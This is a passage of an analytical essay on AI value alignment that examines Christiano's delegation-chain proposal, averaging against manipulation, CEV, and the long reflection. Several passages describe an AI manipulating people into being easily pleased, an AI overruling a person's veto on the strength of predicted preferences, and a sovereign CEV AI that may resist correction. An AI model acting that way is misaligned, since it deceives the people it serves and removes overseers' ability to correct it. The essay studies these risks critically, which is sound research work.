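(999 × 0.05 + 1 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05095,

or about 0.051. The chosen advertisement has raised the average by less than a thousandth. The table adds a restored wetland as an alternative, with invented ratings.

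| Future | After the marketer's advertisement | After any of the other 999 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips everywhere | 1 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| A restored wetland | 0 | 0.60 | 0.599 |

If an AI follows the conclusions of the Maya who saw the advertisement, it will help her make paperclips, but if it follows the average conclusion of her possible future selves, it will restore the wetland. Averaging therefore leaves the marketer with almost nothing to gain from finding the right ten-second advertisement. Maya could get much the same protection by delegating to one of her possible future selves at random. Christiano and colleagues note that delegating to a range of people may be wise when the person one would otherwise pick is unusually likely to choose badly.

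For the method to work, Maya's AI has to consider what every manipulator might have done differently, as well as its own options. Suppose there are two marketers, and either can convert Maya without the other. Varying only the first marketer's choice does not reveal the manipulation, because the second advertisement still converts her in all 1,000 futures and the average stays at 1. When both choices vary, the chance that a random pair includes a successful advertisement is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2 per cent, and the average falls to about 0.052.

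These questions are harder than the conditional ones in the delegation chain, because another agent's alternatives are harder to define than the AI's own. Maya's AI might know that a marketer exists and wants paperclips, but be unable to reconstruct any advertisement the marketer rejected. Christiano and colleagues hope the same abstract reasoning would be enough, since an AI that can foresee where the marketer is pushing Maya might also estimate where she would have ended up otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain, and describe the whole remedy as a best guess that needs much more work.

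The method also depends on successful manipulation being rare. With the ratings in the table, paperclips beat the wetland once at least 355 of the 1,000 advertisements convert her. No marketer is likely to find that many ways to make her obsessed with paperclips. But all 1,000 might encourage her to buy things she doesn't need, and averaging would then count the result as her natural opinion. So although the method is good at detecting one carefully aimed push, it is bad at detecting the influence of a culture that pushes everybody the same way.

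Averaging can also suppress good influences. If only one of 1,000 political pamphlets would convince a reader in 1750 that slavery is wrong, and she happens to read that one, averaging discounts her new conviction just as it discounts Maya's love of paperclips. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that if many people use AI that ties them closely to their past preferences, feedback between the systems and their users could slow moral change across a whole society.

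The reader can avoid this problem by saying in advance that she wants to hear the best arguments about slavery. She is then no longer indifferent between the pamphlets, and the average should cover only futures in which she hears those arguments. This makes the method work like a list of approved influences, which protects Maya from surprises as long as she can say what she wants to learn from. But it doesn't help her tell whether a persuasive friend is helping or manipulating her.

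Another approach is to limit how far an AI may shift people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have under the AI's influence and those they would have under some baseline. It would limit both the total distance over a period and the distance at each step, so that an AI can't change people suddenly or wear them down gradually. These limits would stop the paperclip advertisement and might also stop the pamphlet. Averaging is less restrictive in one respect, because it lets Maya's values change and only stops anyone from profiting by steering the change.

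### When the unusual future is the sane one

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own remedy. Human minds may depend on air of a particular composition and pressure. A slight change to the air could then do no obvious damage but slowly derange everyone who breathes it, too gradually for any outside observer to identify the moment when things went wrong.

Suppose an AI averages over 1,000 possible atmospheres. In 999 of them, people slowly go mad and come to rate the paperclip future at 1. In the other, ordinary air, they rate it at 0.05. The average is about 0.999, so by this calculation the AI should make paperclips. The calculation has the same form as the one about advertisements, with one exceptional case among 1,000, but this time the exceptional case is the one to trust. The numbers don't show whether a rare outcome means that somebody has manipulated people or that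 they are in one of the few situations in which people can think properly.

They reply that the average is a presumption that arguments can overcome. A good argument would be that one situation, here ordinary air, most resembles the environment people have lived in and is therefore the most likely to turn out well. The AI can apply this argument without understanding why other air drives people mad. It only needs to keep people under familiar conditions where possible and be careful about changes it can't assess, perhaps by shielding people from some of them or agreeing with other AIs to introduce them slowly.

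They reject the argument that a situation is trustworthy because it is what would have happened without intervention. The marketer's advertisement might well be what Maya would have seen if her AI had done nothing.

They also see the atmosphere problem as a general difficulty of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem. Simple caution should work better against changes in the air than against a marketer, who can plan ways around it. This is fair for air but less convincing for conditions that people change on purpose, because those changes may be both unfamiliar and good for thinking. Schools, printed books and antibiotics all changed the conditions people lived in, and a rule of keeping things familiar would have counted against them unless somebody had already judged that they helped.

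Current research on preference change requires the same judgement. *Constructive Alignment* says that the right baseline depends on context, and that an AI used in education might need to be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what to do when people who give an AI feedback change their moral preferences. Developers could follow the latest preferences, earlier ones or some combination. The choice depends on whether a change is "legitimate", for instance because later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, or "illegitimate", for instance because people have stopped considering all the information.

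That distinction is part of what "idealised values" means, so anyone who defines good conditions for thinking has partly defined those values. The AI still doesn't need to know what people will conclude. But the remedy for manipulation requires a view about which conditions let people reach conclusions worth following, and facts about food and injury don't provide one.

### Why the judge should not live in the world being judged

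Even without an outside marketer, the AI has a reason to manipulate people if its success depends on how pleased they end up. Earning money in a competitive economy is difficult, and it may be far easier to make people delighted with very little.

In one possible future, the AI has built up savings for the valley, and the residents rate their own world at 0.7. In another, it has saved nothing but has changed the residents so that they rate their world at 1. If each group judges its own future, the second scores higher. If tomorrow's Maya judges both before any of this has happened, she gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.1, because she can see that the people in the second are poor and easily pleased. Making them still more cheerful wouldn't raise her rating.

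Christiano and colleagues rely on this separation between the person who evaluates a world and the people in it, and call it a special case of a method that Everitt proposed for training AI. The judge asks today's AI what it predicts will happen in the other future, so she doesn't need to visit it. She learns from the AI's honest answers whether the residents are fed, free and able to change their circumstances.

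The point applies to present-day systems too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that once an AI can change what people want, their using or buying something is no longer independent evidence that it is good for them. The more influence the AI has, the more evidence people need from elsewhere, including whether they endorse the change on reflection, whether they can reverse it and how they are doing on separate measures of well-being. *Position* (2026), which favours aligning AI with human aspirations, argues that an AI can win a rater's approval by producing whatever the rater rewards, but can game an outcome only by exploiting the gap between the outcome and the way people measure it.

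Separation leaves some problems open. The judge's preferences may differ from those of everybody in the world she is judging. Someone who dislikes music might give a low rating to a town of contented musicians, whose own opinion of their lives surely matters. She may also favour futures that lead to people like her. An AI that can't gain by manipulating the residents may still gain by manipulating the judge. Maya's judgement therefore needs the same protection as the residents', so separation has to be combined with averaging.

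### Whether this is CEV in another form

The proposal now has a final judge who has grown wiser over many years, a rule that discounts influences she had no reason to choose, and a presumption in favour of conditions that keep her sane. Together these sound a lot like a way of working out her idealised values, so the sharpest objection to the sufficiency argument is that Christiano and colleagues have reinvented extrapolated volition while claiming to do without it.

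Their own terminology supports the charge. They call their proposal "indirect normativity", the term Christiano used for his 2012 version. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes CEV as an early version of the same approach.

The reply is that the two proposals have different parties do the extrapolating. Under CEV, the AI works out where human reflection would lead. According to Arbital, it can't simply predict what civilisation will think in 1,000 years, because the AI itself would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, people altering their own brains might accidentally reduce themselves to permanent bliss. CEV therefore needs a general criterion for which changes of mind are improvements, such as whether they come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

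In the delegation chain, living people make that judgement by choosing whom to trust next. The AI needs only their short-term preferences and rough predictions about later people. Each person or group can also have a separate chain, so people's wishes don't have to agree. *Positive Alignment* likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

This reply works well for ordinary long-term planning. An AI that saves Maya's money because she will probably want it for something isn't extrapolating her volition in any demanding sense. The reply works less well for manipulation, because the AI can only calculate the average by estimating what many possible Mayas would conclude years later, after seeing hypothetical advertisements.

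Rough estimates are good enough to expose the paperclip plot, because 1 is far from 0.05. But suppose most of the possible Mayas would rate a free clinic at 0.62 and the wetland at 0.60, and an advertisement reverses the order. If the AI's estimates are off by 0.05 either way, it can't tell which project she would have preferred without the advertisement. One such push may not matter much, since she thinks both projects are good. A long series of them could take her far from where she would otherwise have gone, and the AI would need much better predictions to notice.

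Having living people do the extrapolation doesn't make the rules neutral either. Someone still has to choose which futures to average over, how much weight each gets and which conditions count as familiar. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are also values, and that people disagree about them too. The averaging rule reflects such a preference, and a person who prizes tradition could reasonably want a different version of it from a person who prizes sudden conversion.

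The objection is largely right about the standard, because the best available answer to subtle manipulation does use a form of idealised values, though a thinner one than CEV. But this doesn't mean the AI must care about those values for their own sake. People can make the judgements themselves, through the rules they adopt and the choices they make, and an AI that only reports and obeys could work under them.

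How much the reply achieves then depends on what happens when a living person and the predicted one disagree. Suppose Maya forbids a plan tonight, but her AI predicts that the last Maya in the chain will wish she had allowed it. If her veto stands, the prediction is only advice, and real people are doing the extrapolating, as the reply claims. If the prediction overrules her, the AI is acting on its own estimate of her idealised values, and a mistake in the definition of the chain becomes almost as hard to correct as a mistake in CEV. In the simple version of the chain, as in Christiano's earlier question-answering design, she has no veto unless the builders add one.

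## Whether people who are kept safe would settle their values well

If real people extrapolate humanity's values, the long-run future depends on how well they do it. The fourth premise of the sufficiency argument is that people who stay safe will settle their values acceptably.

### The case for leaving values to later people

Christiano and colleagues claim only that errors can build up with or without AI, not that reflection will go well. They compare reflection to a bucket brigade, in which people pass water from hand to hand. If an AI acts on people's choices about whom to trust next, they can be as cautious about changing themselves as they were before.

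Later people should also be better equipped. They can learn over many generations and build any tool we could build, including any other kind of AI someone might have preferred in 2021. If they decide a machine would judge better than they would, they can delegate to it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that if these people can't solve the problem, there isn't much hope of a solution.

This is a good reason to think that a protective AI needn't make reflection worse, but it doesn't show that reflection is likely to succeed. That depends heavily on whether people can correct their mistakes. Suppose each generation with sound views has a 5 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous one. If nobody ever abandons such a view, the chance of having avoided one after 50 generations is about 8 per cent. But if each generation that holds a disastrous view has an even chance of dropping it, then in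 the long run only

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent,

of generations will hold one. If the chance of dropping it is 1 per cent instead, the figure rises to 83 per cent.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano says he wants to leave future people, by whom he mostly means AIs, in a situation roughly as good as ours. This is a more modest standard than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which, as Christiano understands it, counts a win only when a longer list of future problems has been solved. Christiano expects only a few large improvements before AIs are so much more intelligent than us that our work on the problem is obsolete. His standard makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the later "people" who settle the value questions may not be human, so their values have to be good enough for us to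 want them to decide.

### Philosophy without a way to check the answers

Wei Dai doubts that people would correct their mistakes reliably. In an online discussion of the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI, he wrote that he was more pessimistic than either about "metaphilosophical paternalism". He meant how much outside help people need, and how gentle their environment must be, before we can expect them to work out what they really value. To do so, they would have to get difficult subjects right, such as consciousness and population ethics (how many people there should be and how well off).

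As Dai reads them, MIRI's researchers think that people need a lot of help, and that providing it is hard but probably won't be what stops them. In 2012, Christiano imagined a person in fairly pleasant simulated surroundings. His later designs left people in a much more hostile world, where they might have to handle manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure.

Dai argues that people's thinking tends to diverge where they have no checks like controlled experiments or mathematical proofs, as it has in politics and religion. He thinks we know almost nothing about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, except that some human brains can do philosophy. Philosophy does seem to make progress, but that progress is hard to define or even recognise. He notes that researchers are still confused about what prior probabilities are, many decades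 after the idea first appeared.

Divergence alone needn't be a disaster. Neighbours can hold different religions and both live well, and the delegation chain lets each person or group reflect separately. The difficulty of recognising progress is more serious. If people replace a mistaken view with a worse one and the change feels like progress, more time won't help. The abolition of slavery is some evidence that people can replace a mistaken view with a better one. But we judge abolition by the values it helped to produce, and people who had changed for the worse would also judge the change by their new values.

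Dai also expects AI to raise philosophical problems that can't wait. For example, AIs might merge into a single system with combined values, because a merged system wastes less effort and shares all information among its parts. An AI that serves people would need to know which terms of merger preserve what those people care about. If it stopped to ask them, AIs without that concern could merge without it. Dai doubts that anyone can predict and solve all such problems in advance.

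Christiano compared these problems to destructive technologies. If people can coordinate well enough to stop anyone using a dangerous technology, they can also stop anyone rushing a philosophical decision. He used a crude model to estimate how much such hurdles would reduce the value of his work on controlling AI. Let *P*₁ be the chance that people learn to coordinate before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without that work, and let *P*₂ be the chance that they do so before the next hurdle. If there is no further hurdle, the work is worth 1 − *P*₁. If there is one, it is worth only *P*₂ − *P*₁, because people who still can't coordinate will fail at the next hurdle anyway. Christiano argued that

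*P*₂ − *P*₁ ≥ ½(1 − *P*₁).

For example, if *P*₁ is 20 per cent and *P*₂ is 60 per cent, the hurdle lowers the value of the work from 0.8 to 0.4. The inequality means that, if people haven't learned to coordinate before AI arrives, they have at least an even chance of doing so before the next disaster.

Dai thought this chance seemed really high. Christiano had argued that AI could help with coordination as much as with destructive technology, but Dai didn't see how even odds followed from that. He also rejected the comparison with destructive technology, because nearly every AI has a reason to prevent a technology that would destroy everyone, but an unaligned AI could gain from a philosophical problem that delays only its aligned rivals. Another commenter replied that some unaligned AIs might find their own values just as hard to work out. An AI that simply wants paperclips would not have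 this difficulty, so Dai's objection still holds for at least some rivals.

### A hundred years in a safe place

Jessica Taylor, whose post started the discussion, offered Dai a thought experiment in which an AI follows three steps:

1. It puts a group of people in a secure box with food, housing and whatever else they need.
2. It gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact.
3. After 100 years, it asks the people in the box what to do next.

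The people don't have to settle everything in that time and can put off some questions for another 100 years. Taylor said much about the plan was unsatisfying, including that only the people in the box survive. She wanted to know whether building this AI would require solving metaphilosophy, and whether the AI would be much less efficient than one that makes paperclips.

Dai accepted that 10,000 of the sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might give a reasonable answer. The original members would die before the group answered, so this would depend on whether they could pass on their abilities. But leaving out most of humanity would lead the others to put their resources into their own AI projects, so the AI would start with little of the world's power. The box would also attract attackers, who might need to get only one manipulative message inside, while the AI would have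 to block every attempt, including those using technologies nobody had yet imagined.

Christiano thought Dai was setting the standard too high. He thought one person thinking for a day would be enough, and ten people thinking for ten days would be better. They only needed to become somewhat wiser without losing their values, and could then repeat the process. The box could grow into a city and later a country. He argued that protecting it should be no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware, since the AI could refuse to pass on messages. The AI would need to understand security and what it means to give people control of resources, but it wouldn't need to answer philosophical questions.

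Dai replied that an AI, unlike a box of people, can check copies of itself against each other, move to safer hardware and redesign its own software. Christiano answered that these defences would work for people too once people could be emulated on computers, so the extra danger would last only until then.

Dai also thought that some progress wasn't enough if the people were solving only the easy problems. They would have to solve all the important ones eventually, and leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many people would vote to go back into the box after the first 100 years. Christiano thought many would be happy to, as long as life inside kept improving.

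Another commenter argued that people who think for a day will arrive at different values from people who think for ten years, rather than a rougher version of the same values. If so, even a small first step affects where the process ends. A different commenter, discussing the third step, argued that if people discover a new principle for making decisions after a century, an AI designed without knowledge of that principle may be unable to understand an instruction that depends on it. The reply was that an AI could aim to do what people want it to do today, which might include letting a better design replace it. That would require the AI to remain corrigible for the whole century.

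Dai and Christiano never settled the matter, because Dai worried about getting bogged down in the details of an unrealistic scenario and Christiano agreed to drop it. Taylor's example shows that an AI could serve people's eventual values without a theory of those values. But the objections show that a safe place to think requires much more than physical safety. Somebody has to choose the people, and those people have to use power with restraint.

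Isolating people to protect them from manipulators would also cut them off from anyone who might point out a mistake. In a related exchange, one participant doubted that they could ever work out their values without talking to other people.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a similar idea for humanity as a whole. In Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keeps it there. It then enters a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they commit to one. Most people could carry on with ordinary life during the debate.

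This avoids the worst feature of Taylor's box, since nobody has to die or stay outside. But it needs a way to stop impatient people from acting first. If one group can send probes to claim distant galaxies while everybody else is still thinking, the reflection may end before people have reached any conclusions. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that, paradoxically, people may have to make some rules permanent to prevent anyone from making everything else permanent. The economist Robin Hanson objects that holding everybody back would take a very powerful world government, which might never give up its power.

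Some people who hope for CEV want to wait too. One participant in the discussion between Dai and Christiano agreed with Arbital that the first superhuman AI should not attempt CEV. He wanted to build the least powerful AI that could stabilise the world, then use the time to decide what to do with the future. His plan differs from Christiano's mainly in that it gains this time with an AI capable of stopping rivals, whereas Christiano hopes that people with patient AIs can keep up with theirs.

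In a later exchange, a defender of the same plan guessed that working out CEV might take a few decades or centuries of thinking, perhaps sped up by AI. He admitted that such a pause would be fragile, because people might use AI more powerful than they could align, make present-day values permanent, or hurry into the wrong theory. His opponent didn't believe that anyone could bring about such a pause, and wanted to use improving AI to develop CEV straight away. If a pause is impossible, the opponent's urgency makes sense, but it means trusting AI advice on the questions where people can least check it.

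### Who asks the questions and who has the veto

Reflection by "humanity" could in practice mean reflection by whoever controls the AI. If a junta controls it, an honest AI may report that a plan will keep the junta in power for 1,000 years, and the junta can approve the plan. Honesty and a veto protect the people who ask the questions, but they protect others only if those others can ask questions too, or if the people in control care about them.

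Yudkowsky meant CEV to include everyone, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over whose wishes the AI would follow. But including everyone in the goal doesn't give them any control over the people who build the AI. A company could quietly extrapolate only its shareholders' wishes, or combine everyone's wishes in a way that favours its shareholders. Even honest builders could make a mistake like the bargaining rule that would have given the future to the cruellest 1 per cent of humanity.

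With a gate, somebody could seize control in any year. A 0.5 per cent chance each year, for example, would add up to about 39 per cent over a century. The main danger with CEV comes before launch, while people are deciding what to build. A working CEV might prevent later coups, but if the builders had corrupted its goal, people might be unable to replace it.

People could reduce the danger to a gate by having many AIs serve different groups, with courts and elections to settle disputes. The groups would then have to bargain, perhaps before they understood what they were giving up. Christiano suggested that two groups with equal influence could build one powerful agent to gain control of resources, then later flip a coin to decide which group gets to use that control.

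Dai pointed out that the groups might value resources differently. Suppose there are 100 units, and the loser of the coin flip is left with 1. Group A values every unit equally, so the coin flip is worth about as much to it as a certain 50. The value of resources to group B rises with their logarithm, so the coin flip is worth

½ ln 100 + ½ ln 1 = ln 10,

which makes it no better than a certain 10 units. If the coin flip is what happens when negotiations fail, B will accept any share above 10, and A can demand nearly 90. Christiano answered that something like a coin flip may be the default anyway, because a group that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has lost everything or can win a war. Secure property rights would prevent that outcome. So the rules in force before the reflection begins may do a lot to determine whose conclusions count at the end of it.

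### A future without takeover may still be poor

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that avoiding catastrophe is only part of the problem. In his main illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives achieve, on average, 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If that best future has a value of 1, making survival certain would add 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1) to the expected value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much.

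MacAskill thinks a society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. A very good future may also depend on getting several choices right. If there are ten independent choices, and safe people who reflect fairly well have an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, they have only about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

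One objection is that a future can be worth just a tenth of the best one only if the best one is enormously better than a comfortable life for everybody. That is plausible if value grows in proportion to resources. But if it grows with the square root of resources, people who use a hundredth of the available resources still get a tenth of the possible value. Someone who cares mainly about preventing misery may also think that a safe and comfortable world already achieves most of what matters. A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to improve values centuries ahead, while people have some idea of how to prevent disasters now.

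Christiano's estimate is compatible with MacAskill's worry. Christiano told AI Impacts that failing to align AI might make the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, and stressed that he had made the number up. He was counting only the loss from AIs that aren't trying to do what people want, compared with how well things would otherwise go. If people would waste most of the future anyway, preventing that loss would still leave a poor result.

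*Better Futures* therefore gives a serious reason to doubt that keeping people safe is enough to make an AI aligned in the strong sense, but much less reason to accept that the AI must care about humanity's idealised values. If the best future is such a small target, builders who tried to write it into an AI's goal today would probably miss it too. MacAskill hopes partly that people will come to agree on what is good and partly that groups that want different things will trade, and both are possible with AIs that leave the decisions to people.

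### AI that helps people do philosophy

Later people will be able to reflect with an AI's help. It could find flaws in their arguments or explain a view more clearly than its supporters do. An honest AI could also say which objections it had left out. But people can't easily tell whether an AI is good at philosophy. In the related exchange about isolation, the participant argued that telling correct arguments from merely convincing ones would itself require solving hard philosophical problems.

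*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* applies this worry to designs such as Christiano's indirect normativity. Such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can solve its philosophical problems, so nobody can test it safely beforehand, and it is unclear what would prevent a disaster in the meantime. The essay suggests that the most promising alternative may be an AI that uses a philosophical method people understand. Hardly anyone has tried to work out such a method, so there is no strong evidence that humans can't.

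The objection is weaker against the 2021 proposal, because its AI can act on rough predictions and wait for real people to do the philosophy. It becomes stronger again if those people depend on the AI's advice, because an adviser that reasoned badly about ethics could report its beliefs honestly and still lead everyone astray.

Carlsmith's 2026 essay on building AIs that do human-like philosophy starts from the fact that AIs will face philosophical questions that people haven't answered for them. He wants AIs to reason about these questions in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and he distinguishes being able to do this from being disposed to do it. A capable AI might understand exactly how a thoughtful person would extend the concept of harm to a new kind of mind, and still extend it differently.

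Dai's objection still applies to Carlsmith's aim, because people can train the disposition only if they can recognise good philosophy. They can spot a plain contradiction or a forgotten premise, but they can't tell when an unfamiliar theory of consciousness seems right only because the AI explains it well. AI help is therefore safest when people use it to find mistakes in their own reasoning, and most dangerous when they let it supply the conclusion.

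### Deferral and CEV face the same failures

Deciding later and building CEV both depend on human reflection, so the same things can go wrong with each.

| Failure | People decide later, with a gate | An AI acts on CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken reflection | Real people come to hold bad values | The AI extrapolates people badly |
| Capture by a few | Somebody seizes the gate | Somebody corrupts the goal before launch |
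| Early irreversible choices | People make binding bargains too soon | Builders launch the AI too soon |
| Cost of waiting | Avoidable losses and dangers continue during reflection | They continue until somebody can define CEV |

CEV has an advantage in guarding against mistaken reflection. Real history happens only once, so if a charismatic leader persuades everybody of something false, there is no other history to compare it with. An AI that extrapolates people in many different ways can limit itself to acting where the results agree. But this works only if the AI predicts people well and the builders have chosen good conditions for the extrapolation. Dai thinks understanding metaphilosophy well enough for this would probably take decades, even after somebody found a promising approach.

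Deferral is better at limiting the damage from a mistake that people later notice. If they change their minds, an AI that still obeys them will change what it does, whereas a sovereign AI with a mistaken version of CEV may resist correction. Deferral loses this advantage once people have done something irreversible. Changing their minds would not bring back a species they had allowed to die out, or undo a treaty that their AIs had redesigned themselves to enforce.

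Waiting loses little if the future is long and the world is stable. In a future of 10 million years, a delay of 1,000 years uses up one part in 10,000, so even a small improvement in people's eventual choices would justify it. People who die of curable diseases in the meantime would lose much more, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues want AIs to provide the basics during the wait. Waiting also prolongs any remaining danger. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is one in 10,000 each year, the chance over 1,000 years is about 9.5 per cent, so a long reflection makes sense only once that risk is very low. Builders can't avoid these problems by choosing CEV now, because nobody yet knows how to specify it, and people would have to stay safe while they worked that out.
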